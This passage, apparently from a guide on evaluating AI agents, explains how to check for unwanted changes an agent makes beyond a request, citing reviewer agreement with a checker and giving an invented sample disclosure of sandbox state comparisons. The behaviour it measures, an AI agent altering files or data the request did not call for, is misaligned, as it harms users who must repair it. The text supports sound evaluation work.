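The rule for unwanted changes needs its own check, because people can disagree about what a request permits. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three people who hadn't written the paper judged a sample of writes without seeing the checker's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes, and the checker's verdict matched theirs on 72 of them. On some other writes they reached no majority. Reporting such cases separately shows readers how much of a paper's rate depends on debatable judgements.

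For the shop, a disclosure could be as short as this invented one:

> We hashed every file in the sandbox and exported every database table after set-up, and again ten minutes after the agent's last turn, pausing the container each time. We also listed processes and open ports, but did not record network traffic or check the payment company's records. We ignored log files and the column with the time of the last edit. We counted a change as unwanted if two reviewers agreed that the request did not call for it. We planted 20 changes of each kind, and the comparison found all of them except the temporary files.

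Researchers should also publish the diffs themselves, after removing any secrets. Reintjes and colleagues released their validators, run records and saved state along with the tasks. Material like this lets other researchers apply a different rule to the same runs, such as counting only changes that someone would have to repair by hand.
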